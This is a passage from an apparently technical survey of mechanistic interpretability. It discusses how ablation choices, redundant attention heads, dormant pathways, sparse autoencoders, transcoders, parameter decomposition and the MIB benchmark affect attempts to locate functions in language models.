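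The average damage from deleting a neuron grows with the number of functions per neuron. With k functions and n neurons, the losses in a table like the one above add up to k, so they average k/n per neuron. With a thousand functions in a hundred neurons, deleting one neuron does as much damage on average as deleting ten functions, though several hundred functions may each lose only a little.

A tester can also miss a function because no single component has a large enough effect. If 20 neurons carry equal shares of a function, ablating any one of them removes 5 per cent of it. A tester who ignores effects below 10 per cent finds nothing, although ablating all 20 would destroy the function. The edge AUROC is again 1, because each of the 20 neurons scores 5 per cent and the idle neurons score zero. It would fall only if the measurements were noisy enough for some idle neurons to score above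 5 per cent.

Even for a function with just two neurons, the cut-off can determine which ones a tester finds. A tester looking for B will find both neurons with a cut-off of 20 per cent, only neuron 2 with 50 per cent, and neither with 80 per cent. Real methods also need a cut-off. ACDC, introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), removes a connection if doing so changes the model's predictions by less than a threshold τ. Edge AUROC summarizes the results for many values of τ, but someone studying an ordinary model has to choose one value.

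The choice of cutoff can change the result substantially. When Tan and colleagues let Graph Circuit Learning keep 2 per cent of a model's connections, it found 39 per cent of the true ones in the median case. With 10 per cent it found 89 per cent, but only 30 per cent of the connections it kept were true. Testbed builders avoid a similar choice by giving each function its own component. In the superposed layer, they would have to decide whether a neuron responsible for 25 per cent of B belongs in B's key.

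The result also depends on the inputs and the kind of ablation. Suppose B is active in the superposed layer and we replace one neuron's activation with various values.

| Replacement value | B's loss, neuron 1 | B's loss, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 25% | 75% |
| Average over inputs with B or C active, equally often | 0% | 75% |
| Value on an input with C active | 0% | 100% |
| Value on an input with A active | 75% | 75% |

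Neuron 1 has the same activation for B and C, so it helps distinguish them from A but not from each other. If the test inputs never include A, mean and resample ablation will make neuron 1 seem to have no effect. All four rows are correct, but they measure different things about B.

This case would lower edge AUROC. If the key for B lists both neurons and the replacement comes from an input with C active, neuron 1 ties with the idle neurons and the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.75. A mistake by the method could produce the same score. If the task is only to tell B from C, though, the mistake is arguably in the key.

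Conmy and colleagues found that the methods they tested were very sensitive to the choice of replacement inputs. ACDC did poorly on two compiled Tracr models when it used activations from other inputs, but with zero ablation it recovered their circuits perfectly at every threshold above zero. Perhaps some components in these circuits wrote the same values on both inputs, as neuron 1 does for B and C. In InterpBench's trained models, zero ablation gave the results that differed most from the answer key. Success on one testbed is therefore not a good reason to settle on one kind of ablation.

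### When either of two heads is enough

In the layers so far, the separate losses at least add up to the whole function. With redundant components, like the twins that each wrote the whole sum in the adding model, they can all be zero. Suppose two attention heads write x and y, both equal to 1, and the output is

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

which is 1 if either head is working. Zero-ablating the first head gives 1 − ReLU(0) = 1, so nothing changes, and the same is true of the second. Ablating both gives 0.

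Conmy and colleagues used this formula as a test case, and their methods missed one or both of the heads. ACDC removes the first head because doing so doesn't change the output. The second head is then essential, so ACDC keeps it. Testing the heads in the opposite order would have kept the first head instead. EAP scores both heads as zero, because a slight change to x or y leaves the output at 1. Averaging the gradient along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), as a version of EAP-IG does, gives each head 0.5. This finds both heads, but it would also give 0.5 to two heads that each supplied half of the output.

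Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an OR gate and compare it with two others. In an AND gate the output needs both heads, and in an ADDER gate their contributions add up. They also distinguish noising, which corrupts a component in a normal run, as ablation does, from denoising, which restores a component's normal activation in a corrupted run. If x and y are 1 normally and 0 when corrupted, the effects on the output are as follows.

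| Gate | Output | Corrupting one head | Restoring one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) | 0 | +1 |
| AND | ReLU(x + y − 1) | −1 | 0 |
| ADDER | x + y | −1 | +1 |

Noising misses redundant heads, and denoising misses heads that work only together. Chen and colleagues point out that most methods for finding circuits use noising alone. They propose running a method both ways and comparing the two circuits, which also reveals the kind of gate. For example, a connection that appears only with noising belongs to an AND gate. But if the cut-off for one circuit is stricter than for the other, some ADDER connections will appear in only one circuit, and the comparison will mislabel them. The analysis also assumes that there are no other gates between the gate and the output.

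The usual faithfulness test doesn't reveal a missing head. A circuit that contains only the first head still outputs 1, and a method that rewards sparsity will select it over the full circuit because it is smaller. Chen and colleagues also use the reverse test, removing the circuit from the model and checking whether the task fails. Here the second head keeps the output at 1, which shows that the circuit was incomplete.

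Edge AUROC can detect when a method misses redundant heads, as long as the answer key lists both. Ablating one head at a time gives both the same score as an idle head, so the AUROC is 0.5. ACDC keeps only one of the two heads, which gives 0.75. But InterpBench's training discourages redundancy, so InterpBench doesn't test how methods handle it, even though GPT-2 small has redundant heads in its backup name movers.

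### When a patch works through a dormant pathway

In the rotated layer, a direction separated two functions that the neurons mixed. For this reason, many researchers intervene on directions instead of whole components. To patch along a direction v of length 1, they take the activations on a base input and a source input and compute

h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base)v

Patching along a direction v sets the activations' component along v to its source value and leaves everything orthogonal to v unchanged. If the output then changes as the hypothesis predicts, this suggests but does not prove that the model represents the function along v.

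Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this conclusion can be wrong. Their toy network computes three hidden values h = (x, 0, x) from a number x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first value is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries x to the output.

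Suppose we take x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, and patch along (0.71, 0.71, 0), halfway between the disconnected and dormant directions. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is what we would expect if this direction carried x. But patching h₁ alone gives (5, 0, 1) and patching h₂ alone gives (1, 0, 1), and both leave the output at 1. Patching h₁ and h₂ together also has no effect. The diagonal patch changes the output because it adds half of the difference in h₁ between the two inputs to h₂.

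The same thing seems to happen in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. The S-inhibition heads signal to the name movers which name came first. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between the two groups, but earlier work had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used an optimizer to search its neuron activations for a direction that would make the model behave as if the names were in the other order. They did the same for the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured as a logit difference. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

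| What they patched | MLP block, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |

The block has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect the block's output. Removing the disconnected part of the learned direction eliminated most of the patch's effect, and patching the whole block slightly helped the model. In the residual stream, patching worked with the learned direction, with its connected part alone, and with the whole activation. There, the connected part was defined as the part that can affect where the three main name mover heads attend.

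Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on sentences with new names and templates, so the optimizer had not simply memorized its examples. When they replaced the block's weights with random matrices, they could still find a direction that changed the output, and its effect was even stronger. A successful patch in this block is therefore poor evidence about what the block learned in training.

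Makelov and colleagues expect similar directions in most MLP blocks that lie between two communicating components. A patch of this kind needs a direction through which the block could influence the later component, and a disconnected direction in which the block's activations happen to vary with the signal. Large blocks will usually have both. In GPT-2 XL, they found directions that made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", and this effect also disappeared without the disconnected part. They also show that such a patch is nearly equivalent to a small edit of the block's weights. This could explain the 2023 finding by Hase and colleagues that researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

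In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later components ignore, so a faithful direction can also have a disconnected part. In their example, the direction of h₃ in the toy network, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a connected part (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the connected part changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, or 20 per cent of the full effect. The direction everyone agrees is correct would therefore count as an illusion by this test.

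This result depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as Wu and colleagues say the original experiments did, the patch gives the full 5. They expected rescaling to make the problem worse, but the supposedly illusory direction does just as well after rescaling, because its connected part also points along (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, that direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, more than h₃ does. So neither version of the test picks out h₃, and Wu and colleagues are right that the toy network doesn't support the test. The test isn't trivial in this way in GPT-2, where the block has 768 outputs instead of one.

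Wu and colleagues' second objection is that the effect is small. The patch in the MLP block reversed the model's choice of name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a null result. They show that the logit measure can exaggerate an effect. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the logit difference without changing the model's answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to this signal, so one that supplies nearly half of the needed change matters even if it can't reverse the answer alone.

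The reply's own results support this defence of the logit measure. Wu and colleagues looked for the name-order signal in individual attention heads in layer 8 and found that patching any one head reversed the answer in 0 per cent of cases. Patching the two most important heads together reversed it in less than 20 per cent, compared with about 48 per cent for patching the output of the whole attention layer. They conclude that the signal is distributed over the heads. That is probably true, but their measure counts only reversed answers, so a head that supplied a third of the signal, too little to reverse the answer alone, would score 0 per cent.

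The reply is stronger on the experiments with facts, where the researchers optimized the direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues suspect that many directions could force one particular answer in this way but would not generalize to other facts.

The remaining disagreement is partly about units. Both sides accept that the toy network has no privileged description, since rotating its hidden values can put the "illusory" direction in the place of h₃. Makelov and colleagues also concede that the MLP block might contain two subspaces that carry the signal and normally cancel out, with the patch disturbing only one of them. They think this unlikely, because the effect doesn't depend on the block's trained weights and such exact cancellation would have to occur in many blocks. But to call the direction in GPT-2 illusory, they have to assume that the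 boundary between the MLP block and the rest of the model is meaningful. They defend this by noting that heads and MLP blocks tend to have different functions.

For localization, the experiment with random weights matters more than the word "illusion". In a testbed, an answer key for whole components would also reveal the error if a method selected an idle MLP block because a direction inside it could change the output.

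### Checks a tester can run

A tester can check for collateral damage by ablating each selected component and measuring the loss on other tasks. Ablating any neuron in the planted layer causes a large loss on only one function, while in the other two layers, ablating at least one neuron harms several. The other tasks should have little in common with the first, because the toy models of superposition tended to give shared directions to features that rarely occur together. This check isn't possible on InterpBench's single-task models, which have no other tasks to test.

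Ablating components in pairs reveals redundancy between two components. This is practical for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, which form 10,296 pairs, but much harder for the model's roughly 32,000 connections, which form over 500 million. Tan and colleagues derive an approximation for two connections into the same component that uses the curvature of the task metric, that is, how quickly its gradient changes. The approximation assumes small changes and a smooth function. In the OR gate above, the output is flat near x = y = 1, so the curvature and the estimate are both zero, although ablating both heads changes the output by −1. Pairs are also not always enough. In GPT-2 small, backup heads compensate for the loss of three name movers at once. Denoising finds such groups with less computation and works for any number of redundant components.

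A tester should also repeat the experiment with other replacement values and inputs. If a component matters under zero ablation but not under mean ablation, it may write only a constant, or it may carry information that doesn't vary within the test data. Adding other kinds of inputs helps to distinguish these explanations. For neuron 1 in the superposed layer, a single input with A active would be enough to distinguish them.

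A tester who projects out a direction needs to know how large an effect to expect by chance. In n dimensions, projecting out a random direction removes 1/n of a function's reading on average. That is 50 per cent in the two-neuron layers, so the 25 per cent that A loses when we project out B is not unusual. In a stream of 768 dimensions the average would be 0.13 per cent, and a loss of 25 per cent would be strong evidence of overlap. If an optimizer chose the direction, random directions are too easy a comparison, and the tester should instead run the same search on a copy of the component with random weights to see whether it does equally well.

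## Other units of analysis: directions, dictionary features and parameter components

In the rotated layer of the previous section, both neurons mixed functions A and B, but each function had its own direction. A localization method could therefore succeed if it searched for units other than neurons. Researchers have tried subspaces, features from learned dictionaries, and pieces of the weight matrices. All of these can separate functions that share neurons, but the architecture doesn't define any of them, so researchers first have to find the units and then show that the model uses them.

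### Learned subspaces

Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a subspace that encodes a variable the researcher has named in advance. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two-digit addition. A model might compute a variable that is 1 when the units digits produce a carry, as in 17 + 25, and 0 when they don't, as in 30 + 47. If the model uses this variable, replacing its value in the first sum with its value from the second should change the first answer from 42 to 32.

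DAS looks for a subspace where this swap works. With h for the activations at a chosen layer and token, the intervention is

h_new = h_base + QQᵀ(h_source − h_base)

where the columns of Q are orthogonal directions of length 1. With one column, this is the patch along a direction from the previous section. DAS starts with random directions and adjusts them until the network's outputs after the swap match the hypothesis as often as possible. Interchange intervention training, which testbed builders use to plant functions, pursues the same match from the other side. It fixes the location and changes the network, while DAS fixes the network and changes the location.

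In the rotated layer, suppose A is active on the base input and B on the source input, and we want to switch B on without switching A off. Swapping neuron 1 does nothing, because its activation is 0.71 on both inputs. Swapping neuron 2 switches B on but also switches A off. Swapping along B's direction changes the activations from (0.71, 0.71) to (1.41, 0), and both functions then have a reading of 1.

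DAS can therefore handle both sharing and spreading among the neurons of a layer, provided the functions have orthogonal directions. In the superposed layer, the same swap along B's direction raises B's reading to 1 but lowers A's to 0.25. If both functions were active normally, each would have a reading of 0.5.

DAS also depends on the researcher's hypothesis and assumes that the variable occupies a linear subspace. Because DAS trains on the model's outputs, it may find a subspace that affects them only through a dormant pathway. If the subspace is in the residual stream, DAS doesn't identify the heads or MLP blocks that wrote to it.

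### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't need a hypothesis about particular variables. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. An SAE approximates the activations x as a weighted sum of directions dᵢ,

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, where fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

and training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

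averaged over many inputs. The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second favours using few directions at a time, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers call the entries of the dictionary "features", although whether they match the features the model uses is the question at issue. The entries are also known as latents, which is the term used here.

In the superposed layer, a dictionary with the directions of A, B and C exactly reconstructs the activations whenever only one function is active. If B is active, the dot products with the three directions are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and the ReLU leaves (0, 1, 0). If only A is active, B's latent is already 0, so deleting it changes nothing, whereas projecting out B's direction removed a quarter of A. An SAE could therefore separate functions even in superposition, if it found the right directions and few functions were active at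 once.

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. They found many interpretable latents, including ones for the Golden Gate Bridge and brain science. Dictionary size is a poor estimate of how many features a model has, because 65 per cent of the latents in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2 per cent in the smallest.

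The reconstruction objective can also favour directions that the model hardly uses. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues (2024) in which an ordinary SAE assigned 593 latents to a cluster around one high-variance direction. Resample-ablating that direction after the first token barely changed the output. A dictionary trained to preserve the model's output and later activations assigned only two latents to the direction.

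### Transcoders and feature circuits

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the network. To trace a computation, researchers also need to know how latents at one point affect those at another, and MLP blocks make this difficult because their nonlinearity mixes many neurons. A transcoder replaces an MLP block with a wider one with sparsely active units, which learns to predict the original block's output from the same input.

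Suppose latent i of one transcoder is active with strength zᵢ and writes along direction dᵢ, and latent j of a later transcoder reads along direction uⱼ. The direct contribution of i to the input of j is

zᵢ × (dᵢ · uⱼ)

The second factor depends only on the transcoders' weights, so it is the same for every input. A researcher can compute it once and learn something about the connection in general. With SAEs, by contrast, a path through an MLP block depends on the state of the block's neurons for each input.

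This simplicity is a property of the transcoder, and it applies to the original block only if the transcoder approximates the block well. Shi and colleagues point out that the evidence conflicts. Dunefsky and colleagues (2024) found transcoders at least as good as SAEs in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. In Gemma 2 2B, another team found them worse than SAEs on MLP outputs in all six layers it tested. Either result could partly reflect how carefully the researchers tuned each method.

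Marks and colleagues (2025) built circuits from SAE latents instead. They estimated how much intervening on each latent would change the model's performance and kept the latents with large effects. Shi and colleagues report that, on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, circuits of about 100 latents explained most of the behaviour, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. However, the circuits the researchers interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness of only 0.21. The circuits also included the SAEs' reconstruction errors, which nobody had interpreted, as extra nodes. Removing these errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the explanation depended partly on them.

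Attribution graphs use cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and help predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A single latent can then represent a feature that separate dictionaries would each have to learn, so the method also handles some features that are spread across layers. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) built a replacement model that gives exactly the same output as the original on a chosen prompt, because error nodes supply whatever the transcoders miss and the attention patterns are copied from the original. Since those patterns are copied, the graph doesn't explain why a head attended where it did.

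*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) objects that feature circuits may partly reflect the abstractions researchers choose. For example, a transcoder used to explain addition in one model had a separate latent for each pair of numbers, like entries in a lookup table. In a preliminary report, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues instead replace the MLP block with simple linear maps, only a few of which are active at a time, so one map could cover many sums.

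### Components of the weights

Overlapping directions also make it harder to read connections between latents off the weights. Suppose a later neuron is meant to respond only to B in the superposed layer, and its input weights are B's direction, (−0.5, 0.866). The apparent connection from B has strength 1, but A and C also appear to be connected to the neuron, each with strength −0.5, because their directions overlap with B's. Shi and colleagues report that Olah and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this kind of interference in toy models. In a one-layer language model, some interference was as strong as intended connections, so a cut-off could not separate them.

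Parameter decomposition splits the weights instead. If a matrix W writes the results of three functions along the directions a, b and c, it is the sum

W = a e₁ᵀ + b e₂ᵀ + c e₃ᵀ

where e₁, e₂ and e₃ pick out the three functions' inputs. Each term has rank one, meaning that it reads along a single direction and writes along a single direction. Deleting the second term removes B and leaves A and C intact, even though their output directions overlap. This works perfectly here because the three inputs are separate. If the inputs were themselves in superposition, each term would pick up some interference from the others.

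These terms are hard to find because the same matrix can be split in infinitely many ways. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), introduced by Braun and colleagues in 2025, looks for low-rank components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed on any input. According to Shi and colleagues, it recovered the known mechanisms in toy networks with superposition and with functions spread across layers. Its assumptions could still be wrong for a language model. For instance, mechanisms may not combine by simply adding their weights.

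Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) developed stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which needs less compute and is less sensitive to its settings. It splits each matrix into rank-one subcomponents and learns how important each one is on a given input. During training, it randomly reduces the less important ones and checks that the output stays the same. Each subcomponent has rank one and lies within a single matrix, so a function that spans several matrices or needs a higher rank requires a group of subcomponents. The researchers already knew the groups in their toy networks and left a method for finding them to future work.

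Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) later applied an adversarial version, which searches for harmful combinations of ablations instead of relying on random ones, to a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters. They split about 28 million of the parameters into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 6,500 to 7,000 were in use. The number in use stayed about the same when they allowed half, two or four times as many subcomponents, whereas the number of active transcoder latents grew with the dictionary. The subcomponents could also include computations that span several attention heads.

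This stability is encouraging, but the decomposition didn't fully meet its own requirement that the subcomponents it marks as unimportant for an input be removable in any combination. After 320 steps of optimization, the researchers could still find combinations whose removal drastically changed the output.

### How methods rank in MIB

MIB (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) compares localization methods on GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, none of which was built as a testbed. One track tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding particular variables. The shared tasks are indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. Mueller and colleagues fix the source inputs for the swaps in advance, so that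 every method faces the same interventions.

For circuits, they measure faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

where m is the difference between the logits of two answers. This gives two scores. One is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, which Tan and colleagues also use, so a circuit with f = 1.2 scores better than the full model. The other, circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, so the same circuit has an error of 0.2. The second score is more suitable for explaining everything a model does on a task, including the parts that lower its performance.

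Mueller and colleagues also trained a model with a known IOI circuit, following InterpBench, and scored the methods on it using edge AUROC. The table shows these scores alongside the circuit-model distance on IOI in two ordinary models. The replacement value is an average for "mean", a learned value for "optimal", and the activation on a source input for "counterfactual".

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, distance (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, distance (lower is better) |
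|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, mean | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| EAP, optimal | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Similarity of outputs and inputs | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Attribution patching with IG on components | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
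| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Attribution patching on components | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Exact patching, which makes each swap in full, came last on the known circuit and first in GPT-2 small. Leaving out the random scores, the rank correlation between the known circuit and GPT-2 small is about −0.08, so the first ranking is almost no help in predicting the second. The correlation between the known circuit and Qwen-2.5 is about 0.62, and between the two ordinary models it is about 0.31. These figures are rough because there are only ten methods, but they don't suggest that the model with the planted circuit is an especially poor guide, since rankings seem to change between ordinary models too.

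AUROC is also the only measure that uses an answer key. All the distance measurements use counterfactual replacements, which helps explain why EAP found better circuits in GPT-2 small when it used them too. Exact patching was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. It also tests each connection separately, so it can miss connections that matter only in combination. Mueller and colleagues judge EAP-IG averaged over inputs to be the best method across all tasks and models, although its score on the known circuit was middling.

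### Neurons, SAE features and subspaces compared

MIB's second track tests the units themselves. A method has to find the part of a hidden vector that carries a variable, such as the position of the correct answer in a list. Mueller and colleagues then swap that part between inputs and record how often the model's output matches the hypothesis's prediction. This track adds RAVEL, a set of questions about the country, continent and language of cities, in which changing one attribute should not change the others.

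Mueller and colleagues learned a mask to select the useful raw coordinates or SAE latents. They also tested DAS, which learns its own directions. As a baseline, they swapped the whole vector. The table shows the percentage of correct swaps, averaged over layers, for selected results.

| Variable | Model | Whole vector | Coordinates | SAE latents | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, colour questions | Gemma-2 | 43 | 56 | 48 | 79 |
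| Answer position, science questions | Llama-3.1 | 47 | 69 | 55 | 74 |
| Continent of a city | Gemma-2 | 48 | 63 | 64 | 75 |
| Country of a city | Llama-3.1 | 48 | 52 | 51 | 54 |
| Carry in addition | Llama-3.1 | 35 | 52 | 41 | 52 |
| Carry in addition | Gemma-2 | 30 | 33 | 32 | 31 |

DAS had the best average in 17 of the 20 combinations of task, model and variable, and tied for the best in one more. SAE latents did worse than raw coordinates in 14 of the 16 combinations that included both. No method found the carry variable convincingly, and in Gemma-2 the results were at chance. The models may add numbers without using a carry variable, so the methods didn't necessarily fail.

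The comparison between coordinates and SAE latents doesn't show that a trained model gives functions their own neurons. Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" for any coordinate of a hidden vector, and most of these tests used the residual stream, which has no built-in axes and whose coordinates aren't the neurons of an MLP block. A mask can also select many coordinates at once, and together they may contain most of a direction that no single coordinate represents. DAS has an advantage because it learns directions for the same test used to score it, though the scoring uses separate data.

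The IOI results are more direct evidence about components. GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads carry both the position and the identity of the repeated name. Mueller and colleagues tried assigning whole heads to one signal or the other, and the best arrangement used three heads for position and one for identity. This partly separated the signals, with mean squared errors of 2.26 and 2.67. DAS, which could select directions inside the four heads, lowered the errors to 1.93 and 2.19, so whole heads are usable units here but not the best ones.

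Makelov, Lange and Nanda also studied IOI in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2025). They built a supervised dictionary, using average activations to give each value of an attribute, such as a particular name, its own vector. They could change the name by subtracting its vector and adding another name's vector. SAEs learned interpretable latents for the task but were less effective than the supervised dictionary at controlling the model.

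They describe two reasons why an SAE might miss a variable. A slightly stronger feature can hide a weaker one that also matters, and a yes/no feature can split into many latents that are harder to interpret. A supervised dictionary avoids these problems because researchers choose its variables in advance. This means it can serve as a reference for an SAE on a well-understood task but can't reveal variables that nobody thought of.

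### Dictionaries of different sizes

If SAE latents were the model's true units, we would expect different dictionaries to contain the same ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be divided further).

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. It then inserts latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If adding it makes the reconstruction worse, the latent probably duplicates information already there, and it can replace similar latents in the smaller dictionary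 instead.

Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Smaller dictionaries are therefore incomplete. Many other latents were narrower versions of those in a smaller dictionary, or resembled several of them at once.

The sparsity penalty explains why a larger dictionary might combine features. Suppose a model represents "blue" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1). Describing a blue square with two latents incurs a penalty of 2λ. Using a single "blue square" latent with the direction (1, 1) reduces the penalty to 1.41λ, because the vector (1, 1) has length 1.41. With three colours and three shapes, a large dictionary may learn the nine combinations instead of the six basic features.

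To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 latents. It represented each direction with an average of about 4 of its 2,304 "meta-latents". A latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. In a test of 1,000 latents, GPT-4o-mini used the descriptions of the meta-latents to pick the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance.

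The second SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so a latent may contain more than its meta-latents capture. Splitting a direction also doesn't prove that the model treats the parts separately. "Einstein" could have its own function in the model even if its direction resembles those of "scientist" and "Germany". Either way, the result is a problem for localization, because whether a function belongs to one latent or is spread over four can depend on the size of the dictionary used for the same model.

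### Comparisons with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the usual tests can distinguish a good dictionary from a bad one. They first made artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

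When all features were equally common, three of the four SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3. The fourth SAE, TopK, found 99.9 per cent of the features. It keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, which may prevent training from settling on other solutions. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK found 43 per cent and the other three found 7 to 9 per cent, mainly the most common ones. The experiment is simpler than a language model or a later testbed such as SynthSAEBench because its features occurred independently.

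Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random versions on real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B. The first had fixed random output directions and learned only when to use them. The second had fixed random input weights and learned activation thresholds and output directions. In the third, called "soft-frozen", the output directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

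The soft-frozen version came close to ordinary training on every measure. It scored 0.79 to 0.85 on explained variance and 0.88 to 0.90 on whether GPT-4o-mini could predict when a latent was active. On RAVEL, it matched or exceeded the fully trained SAE. But the headline comparison with "random" directions is misleading because training could still move these directions considerably. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

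With completely fixed output directions, the gap was much larger on some tests. Explained variance fell to 0.58, and the RAVEL score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary SAE. But on a test of whether a single latent could detect a concept such as the language of a text, both scored 0.70. Some of the 73,728 latents may match a concept by chance. Because random directions did as well as the ordinary SAE on this test, a good score is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and do not claim that SAEs cannot work.

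### Polysemantic latents

The latents can also be polysemantic themselves. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that average scores hide this because they give every latent equal weight. On each input, they measure a latent's dominance as its share of the total activation,

ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(x)|

Across the hundreds of SAEs evaluated, the ten most frequently active latents made up a median of 7.8 per cent of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs more than 30 per cent. The most dominant latents were less interpretable than others and more likely to duplicate one another. A dictionary could therefore contain thousands of clear latents and still rely heavily on a few unclear ones. However, dominance measures activation, and a strongly active latent may have little effect on the output.

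Zhang and Wang also explain how testing can fail to show that a latent is polysemantic. Suppose a latent responds to Socrates and to Los Angeles but is active on only 0.01 per cent of tokens. A tester who checks its description on 100 random tokens has about a 99 per cent chance of finding none that activate it. A description that mentions only Socrates would then appear correct.

### Circuits made of neurons

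Given these problems, some researchers have reconsidered neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits of MLP neurons can be as small and as faithful as circuits of SAE latents. Using neurons also avoids additional training, reconstruction error and the need to choose a dictionary size.

Arora and colleagues think earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by measuring an MLP block's output instead of its neurons' activations. As with the units in the CLIP study, there is little reason to expect each coordinate of this output to correspond to one feature. On the subject-verb agreement task from Marks and colleagues, using Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of neurons were about one-hundredth the size of circuits of output coordinates.

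In the task, the model must choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". For each of four sentence types, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to select the neurons and 40 new pairs to test them. They measured faithfulness with mean ablation and also ran the reverse test, ablating the circuit itself.

With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which treats some parts of the nonlinear operations as constants. For example, the activation function SiLU multiplies x by a gate σ(x), and RelP keeps the gate fixed at its current value. A neuron's score is then the difference in its activation between the two sentences, multiplied by the gradient. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in their experiments.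 The approximation affects only which neurons are selected, since the tests use the original model.

About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. Connections were harder to reduce. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections, 10 per cent of the candidates, to reach a faithfulness above 0.8.

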